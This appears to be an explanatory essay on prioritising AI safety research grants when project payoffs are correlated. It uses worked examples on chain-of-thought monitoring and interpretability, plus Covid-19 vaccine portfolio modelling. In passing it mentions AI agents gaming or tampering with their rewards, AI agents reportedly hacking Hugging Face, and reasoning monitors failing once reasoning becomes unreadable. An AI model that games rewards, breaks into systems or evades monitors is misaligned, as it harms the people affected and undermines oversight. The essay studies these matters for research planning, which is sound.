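# Prioritising AI safety research projects with correlated payoffs

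## What it means for safety projects to succeed or fail together

AI safety research is technical work to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Whether a safety method developed in 2026 works on the systems of 2028 or 2035 depends on what those systems are like as well as on the quality of the research. Many projects rely on the same guess about what future systems will be like. For instance, if future systems stop writing out their reasoning in readable text, all the methods for checking that text will become useless together, however good each one was.

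A funder who ranks proposals by judging each one on its own ignores whether they are likely to succeed or fail together. This can be a serious mistake, but in some cases it makes no difference.

### Who pays, and what they have to decide

The companies that build the most capable models, usually called laboratories, employ their own safety researchers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human judgements and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand.

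Governments also fund AI safety research. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, and two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams about $1.5 million each through the AI Forge programme.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates philanthropic funding and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The other twelve funders in Manifund's table total roughly $850 million for 2026, though that figure relies on best guesses and counts some money twice.

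These groups overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all back the UK's fund. AI developers and philanthropic partners jointly set up the AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, in late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A single research group can draw on most of these sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI Safety Research* lists Coefficient Giving, two other philanthropic funders, a university research centre and the AI Safety Fund among FAR.AI's supporters in 2025.

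A funder has to decide which proposals to back, how much to give them, and whether to commit the money now or keep some for later. Staff time can be a tighter limit than money. Coefficient Giving names it as its main constraint and expects to keep rejecting many proposals it considers good.

### The current paradigm and the projects that depend on it

Nearly all leading AI systems today are built using the same approach, the *current paradigm*. Developers pretrain a large neural network on broad data, then adjust it by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Much safety research assumes this approach.

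Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example. People rate a model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Researchers now want to extend this to tasks too hard for the raters to judge, but that work is useful only if developers still train systems on ratings. Another example is monitoring the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. A monitor reads this text and flags signs of a harmful plan, which works only if the model writes its reasoning and that reasoning bears some relation to what the model does.

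Delaney and colleagues classify research on systems whose safe behaviour can be proved mathematically as "safety by design", which made up 3% of the laboratories' papers. Such a proof method need not depend on the system being a language model, but it can succeed only if somebody builds a system that the method fits, which is a demanding condition.

Some research programmes state their assumptions. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk by a member of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed among its assumptions that future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of the machine learning of the time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states a similar assumption about the current paradigm, and says that much of its research would lose relevance if progress under that paradigm stalled.

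### Terms

The *payoff* of a project is the safety benefit it yields if it succeeds and its result is usable on the AI systems that people build. A monitor that reads an AI's written reasoning has no payoff, even if it performs perfectly in tests, if the systems of 2035 reason in a form nobody can read. A *shared assumption* is a claim about future AI on which the payoffs of several projects depend, such as "advanced systems will still reason in readable text". A *world* is one possible way for the shared assumptions to turn out, and each world is given a probability. For example, a funder might give 50% to the world where that claim is true. Payoffs are *correlated* when they tend to be high or low together because they depend on the same assumption. For example, a monitor for written reasoning and a test of whether that reasoning is honest both depend on the reasoning being readable.

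How projects combine is a separate question from whether their outcomes are correlated. Projects are *substitutes* if one success is enough, so that a second adds less, as with two rival monitors for the same kind of misbehaviour. They are *complements* if each is worth much only when the others succeed too, as with an alarm that detects a dangerous plan and a procedure for safely stopping the system once the alarm goes off. Research agendas often mix the two. MIRI once argued for pursuing several directions at the same time both because a system that combined them would deserve much more confidence than a system with any one of them, and as a hedge because some of the problems might prove unsolvable.

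### When correlation changes a ranking

Suppose a funder can back two projects that both check written reasoning. Each has a 50% chance of success, and a success is worth 10 units of safety benefit. For simplicity, assume that both succeed if reasoning stays readable and both fail otherwise. The funder gets 20 units half the time and nothing half the time, which averages 10. Now replace them with two equally good projects that depend on unrelated assumptions. The funder gets 20 units a quarter of the time, 10 half the time and nothing a quarter of the time, which also averages 10.

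The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y], however strongly X and Y are correlated. So if payoffs add up and the funder wants the highest expected total, the *standalone ranking*, which orders projects by each one's own expected payoff, is the right one.

To see what breaks this, let the first project succeed with probability p and be worth a, let the second succeed with probability q and be worth b, and let c be whatever is gained or lost when both succeed. Then

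expected value of funding both = a·p + b·q + c·P(both succeed)

where P(both succeed) equals p·q plus the covariance of the two successes. The last part of the formula is the *cross-term*, the part of a valuation that makes one project's value depend on whether another has funding. Covariance appears nowhere else. If c is zero it drops out. For substitutes c is negative and correlation hurts, while for complements c is positive and correlation helps:

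| How the two projects combine | Same assumption | Unrelated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs add up (10 each) | 10 | 10 |
| Substitutes (10 if at least one succeeds) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Complements (20 if both succeed, otherwise 0) | 10 | 5 |

When projects are substitutes, the one with the higher standalone payoff can be the worse choice. Suppose the funder has already backed the first monitor and can fund one more project. A second monitor has a standalone expected payoff of 5, but it works only when the first one does, so its *marginal contribution*, meaning what it adds to the value of the set already funded, is zero. A rival project with a 40% chance of success on an unrelated assumption has a standalone expected payoff of 4. It adds 2 because it succeeds in 40% of the cases where the first monitor fails, so the funder should choose it over the second monitor.

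Risk aversion is another way for correlation to matter, and the one best known from finance. In 1952 Markowitz, in *Portfolio Selection*, pointed out that an investor who only maximises expected return never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one. He took this as grounds for rejecting the rule, since diversifying is plainly sensible. Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, show what the average hides. They modelled a fund with 40 investments, each with a 4% chance of becoming a runaway success. The expected number of successes is 1.6 with or without correlation, but the chance of having none at all rises from 19.6% to 32.4% once the investments share the fortunes of their sector. Spreading the money over five sectors brought that down to 29.2%. When they added shocks from shared geography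 and type of founder, it went back up to 32.5%. A safety funder could make the same error by spreading grants across many research topics which all presuppose language models. (The strength of the correlation was the modellers' own assumption, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and measure nothing about real funds.)

Risk aversion does not always lead an investor to diversify. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) models investment in technologies that get cheaper with experience. In that model, an equally cautious investor specialises more when two technologies are more correlated, because splitting money between them then gives little protection.

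*Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that philanthropists should be something close to risk-averse. Investment returns compound, so an investor who stakes everything each year on a bet with a 5% chance of total loss will almost certainly be ruined within a century, even if that bet has the highest expected return every year. A commenter replied that the benefits of most charitable grants go to the beneficiaries and are not reinvested, so donors should just maximise expected value. That reply seems right for most safety grants, except those that build up the field's people and reputation. It also suggests that much of what people call hedging in AI safety is a claim that projects are substitutes, so that one working solution would be enough.

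Correlation also matters to a funder who can learn from results and reallocate money, even if payoffs are additive and the funder is indifferent to risk. If the second of the two projects that check written reasoning costs the equivalent of 4 units, funding it before the first project's result is known is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If the funder can wait and pay for the second project only if the first one works, it is worth half of 10 − 4, which is 3. If the projects' assumptions were unrelated, the funder would learn nothing about the second project by waiting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that funders support research that reduces the uncertainties their decisions depend on. However, the answer may arrive too late for the second project to be useful.

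### Krakovna's portfolio essay

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is an early statement of the idea for AI safety. Because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, Viktoriya Krakovna wanted different teams to work from different assumptions, which "makes it more likely that at least some of us will be right". This reasoning treats projects as substitutes, where one success is enough, and correlation between them reduces the chance that at least one succeeds.

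Krakovna sorted assumptions along several axes, the main one being how similar future systems would be to present ones. Researchers who expect similarity tend to run experiments on current systems. For example, if a future general AI learns by reinforcement, it will probably find cleverer ways to game its reward than today's agents do. Researchers who expect less similarity lean towards deriving safety properties from first principles or towards alternative designs. She placed industry researchers nearer the first group and MIRI nearer the second.

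Her other axes concerned promising approaches to safety problems. One was the level of abstraction, from writing down explicit ethical constraints to giving a system values much more indirectly. Another was whether developers specify concepts and goals directly or have the system learn them from data. One paper tried to define "low impact" directly by breaking the world into some 20 billion variables, while another taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from human feedback alone. The last was modularity, or whether developers train one system end to end or assemble many separately trained parts, some of which can act as checks on others.

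She marked the assumptions on this map that she thought were relatively neglected: medium similarity to present systems, less popular learning algorithms, and modular general AI. She also wanted more abstract work on unintended side effects, less abstract work on systems that tamper with their own reward, and a wider mix of direct and data-based approaches to various problems. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* later made a similar case for studying a broader range of AI designs.

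She judged a line of research by whether it "helps to cover the space of possible reasonable assumptions". MIRI's work was quite useful by that test, even though many people disputed it, because no other group combined the same assumptions.

The test ignores how likely an assumption is to be true and how much work it would take to explore. An unexplored assumption counts as a gap whether its chance of being true is 30% or 1%, and whether filling the gap would take two researchers or fifty. Requiring assumptions to be "reasonable" only sets a threshold. The map can also mislead about which projects will fail together. Krakovna noted that studying current systems may teach general lessons even if future ones differ, and her backflip example supports this. The human feedback training used to teach a simulated robot the backflip, described earlier, also worked on language models.

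### Where the correlation comes from

So far the common cause has been a fact about future AI, such as whether its reasoning stays readable. Funders can't control that fact, but where the shared dependence is a problem, they can back projects that depend on something else.

Shared beliefs among the people who judge proposals can have a similar effect. If one adviser overrates a whole class of projects, those projects all get funded and all disappoint, even if they share no technical assumption. The field is exposed to this risk. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars, with most of it waiting on a "tiny number" of grant and investment advisers. The post is a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which has reason to stress the shortage, but Manifund's table also shows that money is concentrated.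 A wider choice of projects does not help much if the same few people choose among them. More independent judges might help, and so might filtering proposals for quality and then holding a lottery, an idea Krakovna mentions in passing.

The remaining source of correlation is how much safety work laboratories would do without outside funding. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* is a forum post written after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It argues that companies spend on safety until another dollar there brings them no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on making AI more capable. If so, outside money for commercially useful safety work mostly replaces money the companies would have spent themselves. When companies become more interested in safety, as the post claims they did after the incident, all grants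 for that kind of work lose value together.

The post presents this as a simplified model, and its conclusion that such work has roughly zero impact looks too strong. The companies might do the work later or less well, and the post allows that people who care about safety probably do it better. But it is hard to dispute that work has less impact if the companies would eventually do it anyway. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues suggested that outside funders fund different research from the companies. They identified three areas where the companies had published little and had weak incentives to do more: safety by design, risks from interactions between AI systems, and deliberately building small examples of misaligned models to test safety methods on. If they are right, a project's marginal contribution depends on what the companies are funding as well as on the funder's own grants. An outside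 funder can only estimate what the companies are funding, because they do not publish all of their safety research.

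## A worked example: four projects and three possible worlds

Suppose a funder has four proposals that cost the same, and enough money for two. The numbers in this example are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

The funder considers three possible worlds and assigns a probability to each. In world A (0.60), the current paradigm continues and models still reason in readable text. In world B (0.25), AI systems descend from today's, but people can no longer read their reasoning. In world C (0.15), AI systems have an entirely different architecture.

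P1 is a monitor for written reasoning. P2 is a way of training models to write faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects what drives their behaviour. P3 reads a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. P4 is a theory of safe AI that does not depend on any particular architecture.

| Project | Chance of success in A | In B | In C | Standalone value |
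|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: monitoring written reasoning | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| P2: training for faithful reasoning | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.270 |
| P3: reading internal activations | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.2625 |
| P4: architecture-independent theory | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 |

A success counts as 1, so a project's standalone value is its chance of success averaged over the worlds. For P3 it is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.2625. Successes are independent within a world, so if the funder knew that reasoning would stay readable, learning that P1 had worked would not change P2's chance of success. The projects' successes are correlated only because the funder doesn't know which world it will be.

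### Choosing a pair

Under the standalone ranking, we would fund P1 and P2. If payoffs are additive, this is the right choice, but only narrowly, since P1 and P2 are worth 0.570 together and P1 and P3 are worth 0.5625.

Now suppose one working method is enough, so the funder wants the highest chance that at least one project succeeds. Krakovna gave an example of this kind of redundancy. A system could have both a direct rule to keep air breathable and a general concept of harm that covers air pollution, so that either would protect people if the other failed.

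P1 and P2 can succeed only in world A. There they both fail with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.725. Since A itself has a probability of 0.60, the pair is worth 0.435. The table gives the same calculation for every pair. (The last column is for later.)

| Pair | At least one success in A | In B | In C | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
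| P1 + P2 | 0.725 | 0 | 0 | 0.435 | 0.405 |
| P1 + P3 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.4725 | 0.1425 |
| P1 + P4 | 0.575 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.405 | 0.255 |
| P2 + P3 | 0.615 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.4515 | 0.1425 |
| P2 + P4 | 0.5325 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.3795 | 0.255 |
| P3 + P4 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.1925 | 0.373 | 0.320 |

P1 and P3 are now the best pair. By replacing P2 with P3, the funder loses 0.045 in world A but gains a total of 0.0825 in the other two. The loss in A is small because P3 also works reasonably well there. If P3's chance of success in A were below 0.175 instead of 0.30, P1 and P2 would be the better pair again.

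The cross-term gives the same answer. P1 and P2 both succeed with probability 0.135, and P1 and P3 with probability 0.09. When a second success adds no value, the funder subtracts these probabilities from the sums of the standalone values, which gives 0.570 − 0.135 = 0.435 for P1 and P2, and 0.5625 − 0.09 = 0.4725 for P1 and P3.

Most real cases are somewhere in between, since a second working method usually has some value. P1 and P3 are the better choice whenever a second success is worth less than five sixths of the first. The standalone ranking favoured P2 only slightly, so a modest overlap between projects is enough to reverse it.

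### What happens if the funder assumes independence

A funder might accept that one success is enough but treat the projects as independent. The chance that P1 and P2 both fail would be 0.700 × 0.730, so the chance of at least one success would be 0.489. For P1 and P3, it would be 0.484. The funder would choose P1 and P2 and overestimate their chance of at least one success, which is actually 0.435.

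If projects are independent and equally valuable, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. The funder minimises that product by picking the projects most likely to succeed, so the standalone ranking is always right in that case. A funder who wants only one success has no reason to diversify unless some projects are more correlated than others.

People do seem to make this mistake. *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching* (Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, 2019) reports experiments in which participants chose which schools to apply to. When the schools used a common priority, so that their decisions were correlated, participants applied more aggressively and left out attractive safety options. Many chose differently in two situations that were mathematically equivalent except for the correlation. Applying to schools is very different from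 funding research, but the structure is similar because the applicant needs one acceptance and the funder needs one success.

Models of project selection can leave out correlation too. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2024) compares ways of combining several evaluators' opinions when an organisation can fund only some of its proposals. Adding up the evaluators' rankings often worked better than averaging their scores or counting their votes. The paper models payoffs as independent and leaves interdependence to later research. Ignoring correlation matters little for the paper's objective, which is the total quality of the chosen projects, but a funder who needs only one success can't assume that the same method will find the best set.

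### How likely the shared assumption has to be

The probability of world A was a guess, so the funder should check how much depends on it. Suppose that it varies while B and C keep their ratio of 5 to 3. If a is the probability of A, then

value of P1 + P2 = 0.725a

value of P1 + P3 = 0.65a + 0.20625(1 − a)

where 0.20625 is the average chance that P3 succeeds if the world is B or C. The two are equal at a = 0.73. Above that, the funder should back both projects that depend on readable reasoning. P1 and P3 are the best pair from there all the way down to 0.33, where P3 and P4 take over. The estimate of 0.60 could therefore be wrong by quite a lot without changing the decision.

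The standalone ranking is also wrong less often than one might expect. Once a falls below 0.58, P3 has a higher standalone value than P2, and the ranking selects P1 and P3 for its own reasons. It makes a mistake between 0.58 and 0.73, and again in a narrow band between 0.30 and 0.33. Even then the loss is never more than about 0.043. (That is roughly a tenth of the pair's value, which could still be a lot of money in a large programme.)

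Each of these values is linear in a, so a funder who is unsure about the probability a can use its average. Someone who thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally credible should use a = 0.7, and fund P1 and P3.

With money for three projects, the best set at a = 0.60 is P1, P2 and P3, which gives a 0.567 chance of at least one success. When a falls below 0.53, P4 replaces P2 in the best set, even though P4 still has the lowest standalone value of the four (0.150, against about 0.24 for P2). P2 adds less in world A because P1 or P3 may succeed there anyway, while P1 and P3 have a good chance of both failing in B and C, where P4 can help. The same threshold applies to a funder with money for two projects if a laboratory is going to pay for P1 anyway.

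### Adding one project at a time

The funder can check every pair of four projects, but there are about 848 million ways to choose ten of 40 proposals. One shortcut is greedy selection, in which the funder picks the project with the highest value, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the value of the set. This takes at most 355 calculations for the 40 proposals.

Greedy selection starts with P1, which is worth 0.300. P3 would then add 0.1725, P2 0.135 and P4 0.105, so it picks P3 next. P1 and P3 are the best pair, and greedy selection finds the best pair at every value of a.

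It works well because the objective has diminishing returns. P2 is worth 0.270 if the funder has backed nothing else, 0.135 after P1, and 0.0945 after P1 and P3. The mathematical name for this property is *submodularity*: a project never adds more to a larger set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. To see why it holds, consider a single world. A new project makes a difference only if it succeeds and everything already funded fails, so

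marginal contribution in a world = chance the new project succeeds × chance that all funded projects fail

Funding more projects can lower the second factor but never raise it. The overall marginal contribution is an average of the contributions in each world, so it can't rise either, however the worlds are defined and whatever their probabilities.

Under these conditions, a well-known result guarantees that greedy selection of K grants achieves at least 1 − ((K − 1)/K)^K of the best possible value. That is 75% for two grants and about 63% for a very large number. Adding the best possible set of K projects to what the funder already has would at least close the gap between the current value and the best value. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those projects separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together, so one of them closes at least 1/K of the gap.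 Greedy selection picks the project that adds the most, so it closes at least that much at every step. With two grants, the first reaches at least half of the best value, and the second closes at least half of what remains.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published this result in 1978. *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) improves on it for cases where the chosen set includes at least half the candidates, such as two projects out of four. In general there is little room for improvement, because *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) shows that no method limited to a similar number of calculations can guarantee more.

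The guarantee requires that an extra project never makes the set worse, that returns diminish, that an empty set is worth nothing, and that the only limit is on the number of projects. If costs differ, a plain greedy rule can spend the whole budget on one expensive project when several cheap ones would have been better. The funder also has to know how the projects are correlated to calculate their marginal contributions correctly. If the funder treated the probabilities as independent, greedy selection would pick P1 and P2.

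Even when all of this holds, greedy selection can miss the best set. Ali and Shorrer (2021), in *The College Portfolio Problem*, give an example in which a student may apply to two colleges and will attend the best one that accepts her. A single score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, decides all her applications:

| College | Value to the student | Chance of admission | Standalone value |
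|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.219 |

College 2 is the best single choice, so greedy selection starts there and then adds College 1, for a total of 0.346. But the best pair is Colleges 1 and 3, which is worth 0.384. If College 1 rejects the student, her score must be below 0.78, which lowers her chances at College 2 more than at College 3. The greedy rule can't drop College 2 once it has chosen it. It still gets about 90% of the best value, above the guaranteed 75%.

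If admissions decisions were independent, a rejection from one school would not change a student's chances at the others, and greedy selection would find the best set. Ali and Shorrer credit this result to a 2006 paper by Chade and Smith. *Hedging When Applying* (2025), the published version of their own work, gives an efficient method for the correlated case. It assumes that a student rejected by one school is more likely to be rejected by more selective ones. Safety projects have no such natural order. P3 does worse than P1 in world A but better in world B, so the method would not carry over directly.

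### When both projects have to succeed

So far we have treated P1 and P2 as substitutes, but there is a good case for treating them as complements. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is not much use if the reasoning is misleading, and faithful reasoning doesn't prevent harm unless somebody checks it.

If the funder gets a payoff only when both projects succeed, P1 and P2 together are worth 0.135, the most of any of the six pairs, while P1 and P3 are worth 0.09. The assumption that P1 and P2 share was earlier a reason not to pair them, but it is now a reason to fund them together, because both are usable in the same world.

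Greedy selection doesn't help here because every project is worth zero on its own, so there is no basis for choosing the first one. The funder has to evaluate whole packages, or treat P1 and P2 as a single larger project. The funder should therefore also work out which projects depend on each other before estimating any correlations.

### Cautious rules

Some funders may not trust their probabilities enough to use them in an average. They could instead compare pairs by their chance of success in their worst world. P1 and P2 have no chance in B or C, and P1 and P3 have only a 0.05 chance in C. P3 and P4 do best by this rule, with a 0.1925 chance in C.

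They also have the lowest average of all six pairs, 0.373. The worst-case rule gives up about 0.10 on average to do better in a world that the funder considers only 15% likely, and it would select the same pair if that world were 1% likely.

A milder rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between what a pair achieves in a world and what the best pair for that world would have achieved. P1 and P3 fall short by 0.075 in A, 0.105 in B and 0.1425 in C, so their largest regret is 0.1425. P1 and P2 do far worse, with a regret of 0.405 in B. P2 and P3 have the same largest regret as P1 and P3, but P1 and P3 have the higher average. The rule therefore leads to P1 and P3, the same pair that maximises the chance of one success.

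That agreement is mildly reassuring for a funder with little confidence in the 0.60. However, the regret rule doesn't use the probabilities either, so it would still select P1 and P3 even if readable reasoning were 95% certain. A funder with any real information about how models will reason should prefer a method that uses it.

### Waiting before choosing the second project

The funder could also back P1 now and hold the rest of the money until the world is known. In A the second grant would go to P2, in B to P3, and in C to P4. The chance of at least one success would be

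0.60 × 0.725 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.5325

Committing to the best pair straight away gives 0.4725, so waiting adds 0.06 if the delay has no downside. If the funder could hold back both grants, waiting would give 0.565.

Waiting usually has a drawback, because the second project starts later. In this example, P1 contributes 0.300 whether or not the funder waits. The second project contributes 0.2325 if the funder waits and 0.1725 otherwise, so waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay cuts that project's chance of success by more than about a quarter. Funders can also stop work they have already started. ARIA, a British public research funder, dropped a line of work in its Safeguarded AI programme when its expectations changed.

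The value of waiting depends heavily on what the funder will learn. Suppose the funder will learn only whether P1 has worked. If it has, the funder already has the one success it needs. If it hasn't, the probability of world A falls from 0.60 to 0.43, because P1 was certain to fail in the other worlds but had an even chance of succeeding in A. P3 is then the best second project, which the funder would have chosen anyway. Waiting saves the cost of P3 in the 30% of cases where P1 succeeds, but it doesn't increase the chance of a success.

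Ali and Shorrer found the same contrast in college admissions. Under early decision, a student must attend the college she applies to early if it accepts her. Only a rejection can therefore inform her later applications, and her prospects are the same as if she had sent all her applications at once. Under early action she isn't committed, so an acceptance also helps her decide where to apply next. One early application followed by k ordinary ones is then as good as 2k + 1 applications sent together. For a safety funder, the equivalent of an early-action result is evidence about the world itself, such as whether new models still write readable reasoning.

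The direction of the correlation also matters. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) studies a case where only one of two projects can ever produce successes and the decision maker doesn't know which. A failure in one then makes the other more promising, whereas a failure of P1 makes P2 less promising. Running both at once costs more but can produce more data.

Simple rules for ordering the work can also fail here. In the classic version of the problem, a searcher pays to inspect options one by one. The best strategy is to give each option its own score, inspect them from the highest score down, and stop when the best value found so far exceeds the next score. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues point out that this depends on the options being independent. If they are correlated, each inspection changes what the searcher should expect from the rest, so the scores would need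 revising.

### Why the proposals may already be too similar

A funder can choose only among the projects that researchers are willing to do. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that competing researchers tend to choose projects that are too alike. They start from the observation that society needs a discovery only once and doesn't care who makes it, whereas researchers care very much about being first.

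Suppose one group is already working on P1 and a second group is choosing between P2 and P3. A group that succeeds alone gets all the credit, and if both succeed they share it equally. The second group can expect 0.2025 units of credit from P2 and 0.2175 from P3, so it gains 0.015 by choosing P3. Society gains 0.0375 from that choice, and the other 0.0225 goes to the first group, which has to share its credit less often. If P3 takes extra effort worth 0.02 units, the second group will choose P2, even though P3 would still be better for society.

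Dasgupta and Maskin's main model has two identical researchers (or firms) who are indifferent to risk. Each picks a project from a range, and the closer together the projects are, the more correlated their results. Only the better result has value, and whoever produces it receives all of that value. Projects cost more towards the edges of the range, which represent more unusual approaches. If one researcher picks a project further from the other's, the other is more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society benefits from this but the first researcher doesn't, so both stay too close to the middle.

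They also prove a version for projects that simply succeed or fail, which is closer to the example. It assumes that all projects cost the same, that unusual ones are less likely to succeed, and that no project has more than a 50% chance of success. It also assumes that succeeding alone is worth at least twice as much to a researcher as succeeding together. It does not require the winner to capture the whole social benefit or researchers to be indifferent to risk. The projects researchers choose are again too correlated.

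The assumption that unusual projects are worse in some way is essential. Without it, researchers would have their own reasons to spread out as far as possible, since nobody wants to share a prize. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, analysed a similar race and found that neither society nor the firms had any preference for correlation as such. Dasgupta and Maskin call their own conclusion tentative and note that the frequency of simultaneous discoveries doesn't prove their point, because one would expect some duplication even from a good set of projects.

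Other models differ on the effect of competition. In *The road not taken*, a later article in the RAND Journal of Economics, more intense competition leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects and duplicate each other less. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) study which problems researchers work on and conclude that a competitive market puts too many resources into the areas with the highest returns. That is a different kind of crowding, since researchers working on the same problem can still try very different methods.

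How far this argument applies to AI safety is uncertain. Many safety researchers care whether the problem gets solved, not only who solves it, which weakens the incentive the argument relies on. But they also need publications and jobs, and an unusual agenda probably makes those harder to get. If that is right, a funder will receive plenty of proposals like P1 and P2 and fewer like P3. Choosing well among the applications would then fix only part of the problem, and the funder may have to pay a premium for projects like P3.

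### Should a funder just back the likeliest path?

Someone who expects today's paradigm to lead to advanced AI might say that a funder should fund only safety work for that paradigm. Safety work may help only once it is mature, and spreading money thinly could leave every line of research unfinished.

The funder should back both P1 and P2 if world A has a probability above 0.73 or if the two projects depend on each other. But it isn't enough for A to be the most likely world. In the example, A is more than twice as likely as B and four times as likely as C, and the funder still does better with P1 and P3.

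The threshold also depends on which other projects are available, and a project doesn't deserve money merely because it rests on a different assumption. Without P3, the funder could replace P2 only with P4, and funding P1 and P4 would be better than funding P1 and P2 only if the probability of A were below 0.50. At 0.60, the funder should therefore fund P1 and P2, even though both depend on world A. P4 works equally well in every world, but its chance of success is too low to make up for losing P2.

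Suppose the funder could give both grants to P1 to reduce the risk of leaving its research unfinished. The monitor would still be useless outside world A, so its chance of success in world A would have to rise from 0.50 to at least 0.79 for this option to match funding P1 and P3. Some projects may benefit that much from extra money, particularly if the first grant is too small to support a working team. A funder who believes this about a project should estimate how much its chances would improve and compare the expected result with that of funding the best pair.

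The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because more than four fifths of the value of P1 and P3 comes from world A. A funder who chooses them is still betting mainly on the current paradigm.

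## Covid-19 vaccines: a funding model built around shared failure

In 2020, a group of economists had to find realistic probabilities for a similar decision about which Covid-19 vaccines governments should fund before anyone knew which would work. Firms normally build factories only after a vaccine has passed its trials. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) argued that governments should pay for factories during the trials and accept that many would prove useless, because the pandemic was killing about 300,000 people a month. The paper's appendix describes the model they used to choose vaccines, in which candidates can fail together.

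### How a candidate succeeds

In the model, a vaccine candidate succeeds only if it clears four hurdles. A vaccine against the virus must be possible at all. The candidate's platform, meaning its general technology, must work, and so must its particular sub-type of that platform. Finally, the candidate itself must work, which includes reaching large-scale production quickly. These were the probabilities in August 2020:

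| Hurdle | Chance of clearing it | Candidates that share it |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine is possible | 0.9 | All |
| Platform | 0.8 for viral vector, protein, inactivated and attenuated vaccines; 0.6 for RNA; 0.4 for DNA | Same platform |
| Sub-type | 0.8 | Same sub-type |
| Candidate | 0.50 in phase 3 trials, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1, 0.14 before human trials | None |

A candidate's chance of success is the product of the four probabilities. For a viral-vector vaccine in phase 3 it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.288, and for an RNA vaccine in phase 3 it is 0.216.

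The economists based these figures on conversations with experts, historical data and lists of vaccines in development, and updated them during the year. They gave higher chances to technologies with a track record. Still, the figures are round numbers that involve a lot of judgement.

Vaccine candidates' outcomes are correlated because they share hurdles. If a viral-vector candidate succeeds, all the hurdles it shares with others must be passable. The chance of success for a second phase 3 candidate therefore rises from 0.288 to 0.50 if it is of the same sub-type, to 0.40 if it is of a different sub-type of the same platform, and to 0.32 if it uses another, equally established platform.

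This can reverse a ranking based on each candidate's own chance of success. Suppose a government has backed one viral-vector candidate in phase 3 and wants at least one success. A second candidate of the same sub-type would raise the chance of at least one success by 0.144, while an RNA candidate in phase 3 would raise it by 0.147, even though its own chance of success is a quarter lower. For candidates that haven't reached human trials, the second viral-vector candidate would be the better choice (0.069 against 0.055), because the first is likely to fail for reasons that are specific to it. The government would have to back five of these early viral-vector candidates before an RNA candidate added more than a sixth viral-vector candidate would.

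### How many vaccines to back

In the actual model, the government chooses how much manufacturing capacity to pay for from each vaccine candidate. For every combination of successes and failures, the model adds up the capacity of every successful vaccine and converts the total into a benefit in dollars. It then averages the benefit over the combinations and subtracts the cost of all the capacity, including capacity for vaccines that failed. The best portfolio has the highest result.

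The benefit comes from having vaccines three months earlier, and depends on how much harm the pandemic does to the country each month. The economists halved that figure to allow for better treatments and other measures. Vaccinating the elderly and health workers comes first and is worth five to ten times as much per person as vaccinating others. The gains from further vaccination shrink again once 40% of the population has been vaccinated, and stop at 70%. A second successful vaccine is therefore worth less than the first, but still has value because it speeds up vaccination. Vaccines are partial substitutes, and the model in effect selects them by how much each adds to the portfolio.

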